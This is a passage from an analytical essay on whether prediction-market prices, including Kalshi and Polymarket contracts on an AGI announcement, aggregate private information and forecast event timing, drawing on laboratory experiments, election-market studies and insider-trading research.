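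The objection therefore does not refute the weak claim, although opinion and private information can be hard to tell apart in practice. One test is whether other people would change their minds if a trader explained her reasons. If an engineer has noticed a flaw in a widely quoted benchmark, and her explanation would persuade others, she has private information, even if she found the flaw in public data. If everyone has heard her reasons and she still expects AGI ten years sooner than they do, the remaining disagreement comes from different priors. Different priors may also largely explain why forecasters who publish their arguments still disagree by decades.

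Changes in a price can carry information even when the price itself reflects little more than opinion. Milgrom and Stokey's theorem holds even when traders have different priors about the event, as long as they agree on how likely any piece of evidence would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not. Their bets on those differences have already set the starting price. When new information arrives, there is a set of prices that reflects all of it, and the change from the old prices doesn't depend on anyone's prior. Evidence that is twice as likely if the event is coming doubles the odds, which moves a price of 14 cents to about 25 and one of 44 cents to about 61 without anyone needing to trade.

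Traders in AGI contracts may lack even that much agreement. After GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, they would have had to agree on how much the model's abilities raised the chance of an announcement, while people were still arguing over whether it was already AGI.

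## Can a market be right when no trader knows the outcome?

In the Glosten–Milgrom example, traders whose independent signals were right only 60% of the time brought the price close to the truth. People with partial knowledge also often produce accurate prices in laboratories and on real exchanges, which strengthens the case against the strong claim. However, some of the conditions that helped them may be missing in markets on AI timelines.

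### Hayek's argument

The idea that a price can combine knowledge no single person has in full goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek's essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek was arguing against central planning, because a planner would need to know what every firm could produce and what every buyer could do without. Much of this is local knowledge, such as which machines are idle or which ships are sailing half empty, that people on the spot rarely report to anyone.

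Hayek's example is the market for tin. If someone finds a profitable new use for tin, or a source of supply disappears, the price rises. Users elsewhere economise, some switch to substitutes, and the makers of those substitutes respond in turn. Hardly any of these people know why tin became scarce, and they don't need to know in order to use less of it.

*Prediction Laundering* (2026), a critical study of Polymarket, describes how supporters of prediction markets extend this logic to forecasting. The logic does not carry over automatically, because a manufacturer passes on what he knows about tin by running his business, while someone who knows about AI passes it on through a market only if she decides to bet. The facts behind the price of tin also already exist, though scattered, whereas some of the facts that will determine when AGI arrives may not exist yet, because nobody has run the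 relevant experiments.

### Clues in the laboratory

Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder tested the idea in small markets where they controlled what each trader knew. In *Efficiency of Experimental Security Markets with Insider Information* (1982), people traded a certificate that paid a dividend at the end of each period. The dividend depended on a randomly drawn "state" and differed between groups of traders, which gave them a reason to trade. Half the traders learned the state before trading began, and the others knew only the odds.

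With repetition, prices came close to what they would have been if everyone had known the outcome. The informed traders eventually earned little more than the others, who had learned to infer the outcome from the price. But this experiment isn't evidence against the strong claim, because half the traders knew the outcome.

In the second experiment, reported in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (1988), no trader knew which of three possible states, X, Y or Z, was the true one. If the state was X, half of the traders learned that it was not Y, and the other half that it was not Z. Any two traders with different clues could have worked out the state together. Plott and Sunder tried three arrangements.

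| What people traded | Did prices reflect the combined clues? |
|---|---|
| One certificate, with dividends that differed between traders | No |
| One certificate, with the same dividends for everyone | Yes |
| Three certificates, each paying in only one state | Yes |

The last arrangement is easiest to follow with event contracts. Suppose the three states are equally likely and each contract pays a dollar in a different state, so all three start at about 33 cents. The true state is X. Traders who know it is not Y will sell the Y contract at any price above zero, and those who know it is not Z will do the same with the Z contract. Both prices fall, which reveals each group's clue to the other. The three contracts together must be worth a dollar, so the X contract rises to a dollar. No trader would have paid more than 50 cents for it based on her own clue alone.

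When a market has one certificate that pays different traders different dividends, a high price could mean that other traders have good news about the state, or merely that they receive larger dividends. Identical dividends remove this ambiguity.

AGI contracts resemble the arrangements that worked. A winning Yes share pays one dollar no matter who holds it, and a series of contracts with different deadlines lets people bet on separate periods. A trader who knows only that a company will not be ready in 2027 can bet against that year without taking a view on 2029.

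Bossaerts and colleagues note that more recent experiments cast doubt on whether markets can combine evenly spread clues in more complex settings. Prices in those experiments were better when more traders had superior information or were more skilled at analysing information that everyone had. Unlike traders in AGI contracts, Plott and Sunder's traders knew the possible states and the odds, could trust their clues completely, and practised over many periods.

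### When the pooled information cannot reach the price

A trader with a valuable clue might hold back, or even trade the wrong way, to avoid revealing it. In *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (2012), Michael Ostrovsky examined whether this could permanently keep information out of the price. His model has a limited number of traders who care only about expected profit, hold different pieces of information and trade repeatedly. He proved that the answer depends on whether the security satisfies a condition he calls separability. If it does, then in every equilibrium the price converges to the value implied by the traders' combined information, even if some of them bluff.

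A simple bet on two coins violates the condition. Ann and Ben each privately see the toss of a different fair coin, and a contract pays a dollar if the coins match. Together they know whether the coins match, but each gives a match a 50% chance whether their own coin shows heads or tails. At a price of 50 cents, neither has a reason to trade. Neither can learn anything from the other's inaction, because the other would have stayed out whatever their coin had shown. The price can therefore stay at 50 cents indefinitely.

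Now suppose the contract pays only if both coins show heads, so its price starts at 25 cents. Ann values it at 50 cents if she has seen heads and at zero if she has seen tails. She now has a reason to trade, and over time other traders can infer from her trades what she saw.

Formally, a security is not separable if, for some starting beliefs and some price v, every trader values it at exactly v whatever clue she has received, even though its true value might differ from v. Ostrovsky also gives an equivalent test. A security is separable exactly when, for every price v, each trader's clue can be given a score so that the total is positive whenever the security is worth more than v and negative whenever it is worth less.

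For the contract on two heads, a score of +1 for heads and −3 for tails works at any price between zero and a dollar. Two heads give +2, while every other result gives −2 or −6. For the contract on a match, let a and b be Ann's and Ben's scores, with H for heads and T for tails. At a price of 50 cents the scores would have to satisfy

a(H) + b(H) > 0 and a(T) + b(T) > 0,

a(H) + b(T) < 0 and a(T) + b(H) < 0.

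Adding the two inequalities in the first line shows that the sum of all four scores is positive. Adding those in the second line shows that the same sum is negative, so no such scores exist.

The matching contract causes trouble because Ben's coin reverses the meaning of Ann's. Most clues about AGI probably don't interact like this, since an impressive test result makes an announcement more likely almost whatever else is true. But there could be exceptions. For example, an engineer may know that a model is unusually strong, while only an executive knows whether the company would publicise such a model or keep it quiet to avoid scrutiny.

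Clues rarely cancel exactly, and in theory a small imbalance is enough to give traders a reason to trade. If each coin lands heads 51% of the time, Ann values the matching contract at 51 cents after seeing heads and 49 cents after seeing tails. In practice, a one-cent advantage is too small to trade on in a market like Polymarket's on Anthropic's valuation, where the spread was 5.6 cents. Ann and Ben would both stay out of such a market, even though they would know the answer if they combined their clues.

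The theorem also describes where the price ends up, not how quickly it gets there. If the traders' pooled information does not settle the outcome, the price can at best reach the probability that information implies. For AGI before 2030, that might be 40%, even if every trader behaved perfectly.

### Election prices and polls

A month before a close election, nobody knows who will win. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) compared the prices of Kalshi's 2024 American election contracts with forecasts from statistical models based mainly on polls. They scored each forecast by its squared error, or Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

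| Contests | Traded on Kalshi | Kalshi | FiveThirtyEight | The Economist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency, national | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.252 | 0.252 |
| Presidency, 56 state and district contests | $47.5 million | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.046 |
| 19 Senate races | $10.1 million | 0.090 | 0.094 | 0.108 |
| 24 House districts | $236,000 | 0.241 | 0.192 | no forecast |

Kalshi beat both models everywhere except in the House. The national result is weak evidence, because the thirty daily scores all concern one event. Kalshi's price for Donald Trump averaged about 57%, and the models gave him 50% or 51%, so his victory favours Kalshi's forecast over theirs by only about 1.1 to 1. The states add little independent evidence, because the swing states tend to move together and Trump won all seven.

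The longer record is more persuasive. Crane and Strumpf point to New York betting markets that correctly predicted nearly every presidential election between 1884 and 1940, though modern polls didn't exist for most of that time. Of the 80 bettors from 1900 whom they traced in the census, 44% were bankers or brokers. These bettors may have known a lot about politics, but they could not have known who would win.

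In the House districts, Kalshi's score of 0.241 was barely better than giving every race 50-50 odds. FiveThirtyEight's forecasts were public, and a trader who bet on them against Kalshi's prices would have earned 58 cents for every dollar staked, before fees. Each contract drew less than $10,000, and evidently too few people thought the trade worth making at that size to bring prices into line with the forecasts.

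Kalshi opened these contracts only six days before the election, and Crane and Strumpf warn that the sample is too small to distinguish the effect of a thin market (one with very little money on offer) from that of a bad week. But if thinness was the problem, it may be worse for AGI contracts. The House contracts drew roughly $1,600 a day each, while Polymarket's contract on an AGI announcement averaged about $350 a day up to June 2026.

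Most of Kalshi's election traders contributed little to the accuracy of its prices. People who made a single trade lost 56 cents per dollar traded and put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. The 0.2% of users who made more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the volume and earned a small profit. Among traders with more than 100 trades, the political leaning of their home area had no bearing on which side they took. Averaging many independent opinions therefore poorly describes how these prices formed.

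### A skilled minority

Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung reached a similar conclusion for Polymarket in *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?* (2026). They analysed $13.76 billion of trading by 1.72 million accounts between 2023 and 2025. According to The Jerusalem Post, they found that about 3% of traders accounted for most price discovery, the process by which new information gets into prices.

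With so many accounts, some people will make a fortune by luck, so the team needed a way to tell luck from skill. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes their method. For each account, they kept the events, contracts, sizes, prices and times of all its trades, but randomly chose whether it had bet for or against each event. They did this 10,000 times and counted the account as skilled if its real profit was higher than in at least 95% of the random versions.

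Suppose someone bets the same amount on ten events, always at 50 cents. If she is right nine times, she counts as skilled, because choosing sides at random would do at least as well only about 1% of the time (11 in 1,024). With eight correct bets she counts as lucky, since the chance rises to 5.5%. Someone who bets on a single event can never count as skilled, however much he wins, because choosing a side at random would do equally well half the time.

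By this test, 54,477 accounts, or 3.14%, were skilled. Another 29% made money without passing, and nearly all the rest lost money. The 3.14% figure alone is weak evidence of skill, since a 5% threshold lets some unskilled accounts through. Stronger evidence is that when the team divided events at random into two samples, 44% of the accounts that passed in one also passed in the other. If passing were pure luck, at most about 5% should have passed again. In a parallel test of mutual funds, the figure was about 10%.

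However, if the test works as Nechepurenko describes, a trader can pass it through habit rather than skill. A trader who only buys No at 95 cents, on events with a true 5% chance, has no information and an expected profit of zero. Yet he has a 60% chance of winning ten such bets in a row, and only one in 1,024 of the random versions would match that record. He would usually pass, and would be just as likely to pass in a second sample. Some of the 44% may be traders like him.

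The team's other evidence does not depend on that test of profits in the same way. Gómez-Cram reports in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that the skilled minority's trades predicted later prices as well as outcomes, and that these traders reacted to news immediately. Most other accounts added trading volume without improving accuracy, and their losses paid for the minority's gains, much as in the models of Kyle and of Glosten and Milgrom.

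He also reports that Polymarket's contracts on company earnings were right 78% of the time on the day before the announcement, against 62% for Wall Street analysts. That comparison can't settle the dispute over the strong claim, since some people in each company knew the figures by then.

Two objections limit what the 3% figure shows about who must take part. The first is that 3% can still be many people. Futurism's *Crowd Control* put it at about 21,000 of Polymarket's monthly users, and the price may depend on combining what thousands of them know. The same share of the 504 traders in Polymarket's AGI contract would be about 16 people.

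The other is that the test does not distinguish skill from inside access. As Nechepurenko points out, a person who reads basketball injury reports faster than anyone else passes it in the same way as one who trades on state secrets. Sport, politics and cryptocurrency made up about 90% of the volume in the study, and the skills they reward have little in common, so a good record in basketball markets is no reason to trust a trader's views on AGI.

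The test is also badly suited to finding insiders, because they may bet only once. Three accounts made well-timed bets on the fall of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, shortly before American forces seized him in January 2026, and the test classed all three as lucky. To find such cases, the team flagged 1,950 accounts that opened within a week before an event, traded only in that event and stopped trading afterward. Each had also traded at least $1,000 and made at least $1,000 in profit. The flagged accounts' trades predicted outcomes strongly, but the profit requirement would produce that pattern even if every account belonged to a lucky newcomer with no inside information.

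Bossaerts and colleagues looked for informed traders in another way, by studying how people responded to prices. Their main data came from a year and a half of forecasting markets on world events and finance, in which participants shared about £70,000 in rewards. An automated market maker set the prices with a fixed formula. Moving a two-outcome market from 30% to 60%, for example, would take about 84 of the 1,000 points each trader received. Traders therefore had enough points to push a price to their own estimate, and the price at which they stopped showed roughly what they believed.

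In Kyle's model, an informed trader buys when the price is below her estimate and sells when it is above. If she pushes the price up to 60% and it later falls to 45%, she should buy again, and if it rises to 75%, she should sell. Bossaerts and colleagues identified the traders who behaved this way without looking at whether they turned out to be right. The researchers then compared how well the prices before and after each trade separated events that happened from those that did not.

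Trades by people who kept returning to their own estimate made prices more accurate, and their larger trades helped more. Everyone else's large trades made prices less accurate, as one would expect of noise. The result also held in four other sets of markets, where scientists bet on whether published experiments would replicate. However, the same trader could be informed in one market and not in another. The trader who most often showed the pattern of returning to their own estimate did so in 64 markets and failed to in 42 others.

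The type of market may also affect accuracy. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) reports an experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. Markets with an automated market maker of this kind were more accurate than markets that matched buyers with sellers, as Kalshi and Polymarket do.

An exchange might still lose accuracy if it discarded the other 97%. The tennis prices that Brown and Yang studied became less accurate during football tournaments, even though pre-match bets were only about 18% less frequent and their average size hardly changed. The missing bettors may each have had some information, or they may have had none and their absence made research less profitable for informed bettors.

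### When one person holds the missing information

The examples so far favour the view that partial knowledge is enough, but *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a study of the play-money site Manifold, comes closer to supporting the strong claim. It examined 6,150 markets in which people asked about their own future, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The person who asked could usually influence the outcome, knew how the work was going, and was free to trade.

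Final prices in these markets averaged 49.4%, but 45.0% of the events happened. Markets on outside events overestimated by 0.9 points. The error was larger where the outcome was still in doubt. In markets with a final price between 20% and 80%, the actions people had asked about happened 9.4 points less often than the price implied.

The bias came from the other traders. Nearly all the markets opened at 50%. During the first day, human traders other than the creator pushed prices on outside events down by an average of 4.5 points, towards the lower rate at which such events happen. They lowered prices on people's own goals by only 0.8 points, even though fewer than half of those goals were met. There is no sign that they were simply being kind to friends, since traders who had dealt with the person before picked the winning side no more often than strangers did.

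In markets that people created about themselves, the creators' own trades supplied 38% of the price's movement towards the eventual outcome over the market's life, compared with 9% in markets on outside events. Almost half of the creators' contribution came in the last day. Chen and colleagues also tried to correct the prices statistically, using the errors in earlier markets, but this improved later forecasts by only 1.5%. The main problem was that prices distinguished poorly between people who would succeed and people who would fail, and no general adjustment can supply that information.

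Even so, these markets do not support the strong claim. Other people's trades moved prices 18.7 points towards the outcome on average, compared with 10.6 points for the person in question. Some of the others may have been reacting to hints, because the creators of half the markets also posted comments, but such hints are also partial knowledge.

AGI contracts are fairly similar. OpenAI controls whether it announces AGI, much as a Manifold user controls whether she goes to the gym, and outsiders see the stated ambition much more clearly than the progress towards it. If traders are as optimistic about companies' goals as they are about each other's, AGI prices may be too high, and may stay that way until people with inside knowledge trade or the company publishes something. The comparison is only suggestive, because Manifold's markets had a median of nine traders besides the creator, and play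 money gives people less reason to correct a flattering price.

### What AI dates may lack

In the second Plott–Sunder experiment, the clues together gave a complete answer. Election bettors may have different sources in different places, and sports bettors can follow different teams. Outside traders in AGI contracts are probably more like the customers who shared one signal. The people who know separate pieces work on separate projects, often at rival companies, and most may never trade. Even if they all traded, their combined knowledge might leave the date uncertain by a decade.

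The second difference is how often traders learn whether they were right. The Polymarket study covered 98,906 events and used ten events as the minimum for judging an account. A contract on the first announcement of AGI can pay Yes only once. Until then, everyone who buys No wins at each deadline. At the yearly chance of about 13% implied by Kalshi's ladder, a trader who bought No every year at a fair price would win ten years in a row about a quarter of the time, without knowing anything. She would then pass the test for skill and have more money to bet with, so the price would move further towards her opinion. The traders she had beaten might have understood AI better and been wrong about the timing by a year.

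Election markets had a third advantage in public data. Pollsters ask voters how they intend to vote, and past elections show how far such polls tend to miss. A trader can start from that record and look for what it leaves out. Benchmark scores are just as public, but no such record shows what score to expect before an AGI announcement. Contracts on the release of a company's next model are much more like election contracts, because companies release models several times a year and a trader who misreads the signs finds out within weeks.

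## How well do market prices tell when something will happen?

Election traders know the date of the vote and only have to predict who will win, but traders in AGI contracts also have to predict when the event will happen. A trader who correctly predicts that OpenAI will announce AGI would still lose a bet on 2027 if the announcement came in 2029. Prices on other contracts with deadlines are therefore a closer comparison for AGI prices than election prices are.

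Fan, Sun and Zhao (*Whether Is Not When*, 2026) examined all 1.24 billion trades on Polymarket between November 2022 and September 2026. They asked whether prices gave early warning of strikes, ceasefires and similar events, as an article in a US Army intelligence bulletin had proposed.

### Events that prices missed

Polymarket reported in 2025 that its prices were right 90.4% of the time a month before resolution, counting a price as right if it was on the correct side of 50 cents. But 74% of its Yes/No markets resolve No, so someone who always answered No would be right that often while missing every event that happened. Fan and colleagues therefore looked at recall, the share of actual events that had been priced at 50 cents or more beforehand.

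The researchers identified 208 events that happened without a public schedule, drawn from 3,686 markets on geopolitical conflicts. An AI agent searched the web at least twice for the first public report of each event, and the researchers dropped events if the times it found still differed by more than six hours. For comparison, they used 51 interest-rate decisions by five central banks, whose dates traders knew in advance.

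One day before the first report, prices favoured 109 of the 193 geopolitical events with a contract trading (56%) and all 51 rate decisions. A week before, the figures were 43% and 98%. Many prices moved only in the last hours. The geopolitical share rose to 64% six hours ahead and 78% one minute ahead, though some of this rise may reflect earlier reports that the searches missed.

Rate decisions have the advantage of a known date, and central banks also hint at what they will decide. Among the geopolitical events, the median price a day ahead was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, but 32 cents for military strikes and for ceasefires. Governments often prepare meetings in public but have to keep a surprise attack secret.

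Prices can be correct even when recall is low. If 100 possible events each have a 30% chance and all trade at 30 cents, about 30 will happen, and recall will be zero even though every price was correct. The 56% figure measures how much traders could foresee, which is what matters to someone who wants a warning.

### The strike on Iran

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel struck Iran. Over the year, Polymarket listed contracts with 63 deadlines for a US strike, and 25 were still trading a week before it happened. At that point, the contract for a strike by 28 February traded at 20 cents, the one for 31 March at 63 cents and the one for 31 December at 75 cents. Traders thought a strike in 2026 was likely, but they saw only about a 27% chance (20/75) that it would come by the end of February if one happened that year.

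Seven of the 25 contracts expired before the strike and resolved No. The other 18 resolved Yes, but only the eight with deadlines at the end of March or later had been priced above 50 cents. A reader would have thought a strike unlikely from the February price alone, and would have had no hint from the December price alone that it was a week away.

Traders had also expected a strike too early. On 14 January, the contract for 31 January reached 78 cents, and it later resolved No. The contract for 28 February traded near 60 cents on 30 January but had fallen to 7 cents by the day before the strike. If the daily chance of a strike had stayed constant, the price would have fallen to between 3 and 6 cents by then, because so little of the month was left. Traders may not have become more doubtful about a strike, but they did not foresee that it was about to happen.

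The same pattern appears across other events. Among contracts on the dated events, the median price one day before the event was 10 cents if the deadline fell within a day after the event, and 78 cents if it fell at least 90 days after.

### Separating whether from when

To measure this, Fan and colleagues read each deadline ladder as one forecast of the event's date. The price of the last deadline gives π, the probability that the event happens by then. Dividing an earlier deadline's price by π gives G, the probability that the event happens by that earlier deadline if it happens by the last one.

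They scored each forecast by the logarithm, to base 2, of the probability it gave to what actually happened. For an event that happens between two neighbouring deadlines, that probability is π times the difference between their values of G, so the score splits exactly:

log₂(probability) = log₂ π + log₂(difference in G).

The first term scores whether the event happens, and the second scores when. If the event does not happen by the last deadline, the score is log₂(1 − π) and the second term is zero.

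A week before the strike, the Iran ladder's prices implied a 20% chance for the correct period, using only the three deadlines above. The ladder's score was log₂ 0.20 = −2.32, made up of −0.42 (log₂ 0.75) for whether the strike would happen and −1.91 (log₂ 0.267) for when.

To score timing, Fan and colleagues compared market prices with a reference forecast that had the same π but a constant daily chance, so it contained no information about the date. For Iran, this reference would have given about a 3% chance of a strike by 28 February. The actual price was about 6.5 times as high, a gain of 2.7 bits. Each bit represents a doubling of the probability assigned to what happened.

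On 14 January, the prices did much worse than the reference. If the December contract stood at 90 cents that day and the January contract at 78 cents, the prices left only a 12% chance for the rest of the year, while the reference would have left 79%. The prices would then have lost about 2.7 bits relative to the reference, which would cancel the later gain.

The full analysis covered 282 of the 338 ladders Fan and colleagues assembled and included 12,573 forecasts, one per ladder per day. The reference for forecasts of whether an event would happen was how often events with a similar time left had happened.

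| What the prices forecast | Average gain over the reference | Reduction in log loss | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the event happens | 0.25 bits | 28% | 23% to 37% |
| When it happens | 0.04 bits | 9% | −7% to 26% |

Only about one eighth of the information in prices concerned timing. Prices put about 19% more probability than the reference on the correct answer to whether an event would happen, and about 3% more on the correct answer to when it would happen.

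Part of this imbalance comes from the method, because two thirds of the forecasts were for events that never happened within the ladder and so could not show a timing gain. But when the event did happen, the gain was still only 0.11 bits, or about 8% more probability on the right period.

Almost all the timing information (96%) came from days when the ladder's prices already implied at least a 50% chance of the event. When the implied chance was below 20%, prices predicted the date less accurately than assuming a constant daily chance did.

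The interval for the timing gain includes zero, so prices may have contained no information about dates beyond the constant daily chance. The 338 ladders came from only 45 storylines, such as the confrontation between the US and Iran, and the results varied a lot between them. Prices clearly beat another reference, fitted to how quickly such events had happened in other storylines, but that reference placed dates less accurately than the constant daily chance.

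Fan and colleagues also took a forecast date from each ladder's prices on the day before the event, using the first deadline priced at 50 cents or more. Of the 50 events with a suitable ladder, 42 had such a deadline. It fell a median of 18 days after the event, and only 11 of the 42 fell within three days of it. These dates could hardly have been too early, because every contract still trading expired after the forecast was made. The error also depended on which deadlines Polymarket had listed, so 18 days is not the typical error of a forecast made at any other time.

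The whole ladder still gave better warnings than a single contract. To estimate the chance of an event within seven days, Fan and colleagues assumed a constant daily chance between neighbouring deadlines. When this estimate reached 50%, the event followed within a week 44.5% of the time, compared with 24.1% for a single contract with a deadline at least a week away. But the ladder gave fewer warnings and caught only 18.8% of the events, compared with 43.5% for the single contract. When the ladder was set to catch half of the events, about three in four of its warnings were false alarms.

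### Insiders who bet on dates

The same split applies to traders' profits. Suppose someone bought Yes on a strike by 28 February at 20 cents, when the December contract cost 75 cents.

| What happens | Profit per share | Part from whether | Part from when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike by 28 February | +80.0¢ | +6.7¢ | +73.3¢ |
| Strike later in 2026 | −20.0¢ | +6.7¢ | −26.7¢ |
| No strike in 2026 | −20.0¢ | −20.0¢ | 0¢ |

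More than 90% of the winning profit comes from being right about the date. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes six new accounts that made about $1.2 million this way, buying the February contract for as little as 10 cents. One account first traded 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance, and made about $553,000.

To see how common such trades were, Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each pairing of an account and a market on five signals: how large the bet was for that trader and for that market, how soon before the event it came, how much profit it made, and how consistently the trader bet on one side. They flagged 210,718 pairings, in which traders won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million.

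The win rate is less impressive than it looks because profit helped a bet qualify. In Business Insider's *'Informed' traders on Polymarket netted $143 million in 'anomalous' profit since 2024* (2026), the statistician Harry Crane similarly objected that winning bets got more weight than losing bets of the same type. Most of the 20 most suspicious trades were on the 2024 election, where nobody could have known the result in advance. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts himself calls the method "just a statistical screen" and counts traders who built detailed election models as informed.

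Better evidence comes from bets that researchers selected without looking at the result. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* cites an earlier finding that bets of at least $2,500 on military markets, placed at 35 cents or less, won more than half the time. At fair prices, no more than 35% should have won. But one strike can settle many bets at once, so a few events could account for much of the excess.

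The group also identified 152 accounts that it considered most likely to be military insiders. According to IBTimes UK's *152 Wallets on Trump Jr.-Linked Polymarket Made $8M*, these accounts won 97.2% of their bets and made about $8 million. The group had chosen them partly for their success, so their win rate doesn't measure how much they knew. The group acknowledged that luck was a possible explanation. It also found that large traders and automated accounts appeared to copy these bets, which would help the price reflect any inside knowledge.

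Fan and colleagues tested whether anyone's trades revealed dates before prices did. They grouped accounts into new ones, very large ones, those with a record of timing profits, and the rest. After accounting for current prices, they found that no group's net buying over the previous 24 hours helped predict an event within one or three days. For events within three days, prices alone gave a higher probability to a day that preceded an event than to a day that did not in 93.5% of comparisons. Adding the groups' trades lowered this to 92.3%.

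Some accounts seem to be good at timing. Fan and colleagues estimated that 7% to 11% of accounts that traded in at least ten ladders had real skill, and many accounts that did well in the earlier ladders also did well in the later ones. These accounts were mostly large, and they posted offers and waited for others to accept in 62% of their trading by volume, compared with 36% for other accounts. Some may have made money by selling to people who were too eager to bet on an early date, which doesn't require knowing the actual date.

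The test does not rule out insiders. If their trades had moved the price, the forecast that the test tried to improve already included their information. The researchers also read the ladders only once a day, at midnight UTC, so they would usually miss a purchase made an hour before the news.

The Iran contract rose from 7 cents the day before the strike to about 17 cents 71 minutes before the news. Insider buying may have caused some of that rise, but the price still implied that No was more likely. If the traders behind those accounts did know the date, their presence was not enough to make the price informative in time. The strong claim is only that such traders are necessary, but they may wait until the last hour or bet too little to move the price far.

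### How much of the move comes before the news

Another way to look for inside information is to measure how far the price moves before the public learns of the event. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, uses the score

(price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price).

If a contract opens at 20 cents, reaches 60 just before the news and pays a dollar, the score is 0.5, because half of the move came before the news. A high score does not prove that anyone had inside information, since good public analysis would also raise it.

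Scores for contracts with deadlines need a correction because the price normally falls as the deadline approaches and the event hasn't happened. Suppose a 100-day contract opens at 40 cents and the event happens on day 80. If the daily chance of the event stayed constant, the price would have fallen to 9.7 cents by then, giving a score of about −0.5 even if nobody had traded on false information. Nechepurenko therefore compares the last price before the news with the price expected from the passage of time alone. If insiders had kept the price at 30 cents, the uncorrected score would still be −0.17, but the corrected score would be 0.34.

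Of 12,708 markets where insider trading seemed plausible, Nechepurenko could score only 88, and only 12 of those scores stayed roughly the same after small changes to the assumed time of the event. Contract wording caused most of the exclusions, because terms such as "strike" and "custody" did not identify a single moment. In an independent check of a sample of dates, only 57.8% exactly matched the original dates.

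The date chosen for the event can change the sign of the score. For the contract on a strike on Iran by 30 April, dating the event from news articles gave a score of +0.11, while dating it from the contract's resolution gave −0.33. Only one of 32 markets from publicly documented insider cases could be scored. It was on the approval of a Bitcoin fund, and its score was close to zero.

The median score was negative in every group of the 88 markets. Correcting for the passage of time raised the median for formal regulatory decisions since late 2024 from −0.21 to −0.02, which accounts for nearly all of that group's negative score. The median for scheduled regulatory announcements from the same period stayed at about −0.8. These results give little sign of widespread leaks, but there are too few usable markets to conclude that leaks are rare.

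An AGI announcement would have a clear time, so it could be scored this way. The arrival of AGI itself probably could not, because people would disagree about the date at least as much as they disagree about what counts as a strike.

### Accuracy at different distances

Forecasts should improve as an event gets closer, but comparing different contracts can hide this. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav examined forecasts on Metaculus and on PredictionBook, a site where people record their predictions. On both sites, forecasts on the same question became more accurate as it neared resolution. When niplav compared different questions, the pattern was unclear on Metaculus and absent on PredictionBook, perhaps because people ask easier questions about the distant future.

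*Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026) compared prices for the same 679 Polymarket contracts seven days and one day before resolution. Its figures imply that the average gap between the price and the outcome fell from about 15.5 cents to 9.0 cents. All the contracts were among the 1,000 most traded, so prices for less-traded contracts may be less accurate. The passage of time alone would explain some of the improvement.

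Over longer periods, there is evidence of bias as well as error. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to estimate a slope b that relates prices to outcomes. Leaving aside any general lean towards Yes or No,

true odds = (odds implied by the price)ᵇ.

A slope of 1 means prices match the true chances, and a higher slope means they are too close to 50 cents. On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour and 1.32 more than a month ahead. With a slope of 1.32, an event priced at 70 cents would happen about 75% of the time, and one priced at 14 cents about 8%.

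That correction may not apply to an AGI price of 14 cents. Le pooled different contracts at each time to resolution, and the slope beyond a month ranged from 0.96 for entertainment to 1.74 for sports. No category covered technology. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, did find a bias in the same direction on Metaculus and PredictionBook. Forecasters there overestimated the chance of Yes, and more so when resolution was further away.

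AGI contracts can run for years, and hardly any forecasts made that far ahead have been tested. *exploring metaculus community predictions* found only eight Metaculus questions with forecasts from five years before resolution that could be scored. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes a further problem for markets, which is that distant contracts attract less money.

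### From wars to AGI

The evidence on timing comes from geopolitical events on a single exchange, Polymarket, mostly over weeks or months. Like those events, an AGI announcement would have no public schedule, but it could be more like a summit, which prices usually predicted, or more like an airstrike, which they predicted less often. OpenAI might prepare the public for months or tell almost nobody. Mitts and Ofir mention a trader who appeared to know in advance about the launch of OpenAI's browser, so information about some of the company's plans may reach the market early.

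Kalshi's AGI ladder contained very little information about timing. It implied a nearly constant yearly chance of an announcement, which is close to the reference forecast that Fan and colleagues used to represent no knowledge of the date. With the same 44% chance of an announcement before 2030, the reference would have given 10.5% before 2027 and 23.4% before 2028, while Kalshi's April prices were 15% and 26%. The ladder would score about half a bit better than the reference if the announcement came in 2026, and slightly worse if it came in any later year before 2030.

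The 44% is also below the level at which the geopolitical ladders became informative about dates. If AGI contracts behave the same way, their prices may become useful for predicting the date only once traders already think an announcement is more likely than not.

AGI contracts have no track record yet. Nobody can measure recall until an announcement happens, and the measurement would then rest on a single event, however many deadlines that event settled. A good record on model-release contracts would be a poor substitute, because it would mostly show how well traders predict when a company will release products it has already built.

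## Who could know when transformative AI will arrive?

People inside AI companies are the obvious candidates to be informed traders in AGI contracts. They see models before the public does, and some of them decide what their company will release and announce. But most of what they know concerns the next few weeks or months, while Kalshi's AGI contracts run to the end of 2029 and the economic effects of AI could come even later.

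### How far ahead inside knowledge reaches

The table sorts private information about AI by how far ahead it is likely to help a trader. The ranges are rough.

| What someone knows | Who might know it | Reach | Contracts it helps to price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A launch date | Product staff, business partners, journalists with advance notice | Days or weeks | Release of a model by a given day |
| Unpublished test results | Researchers, safety testers, outside evaluators | Months | Benchmark scores, best model at the end of a month |
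| Compute orders and training plans | Executives, chip suppliers, data-centre builders | One to three years | AGI contracts with deadlines in that period |
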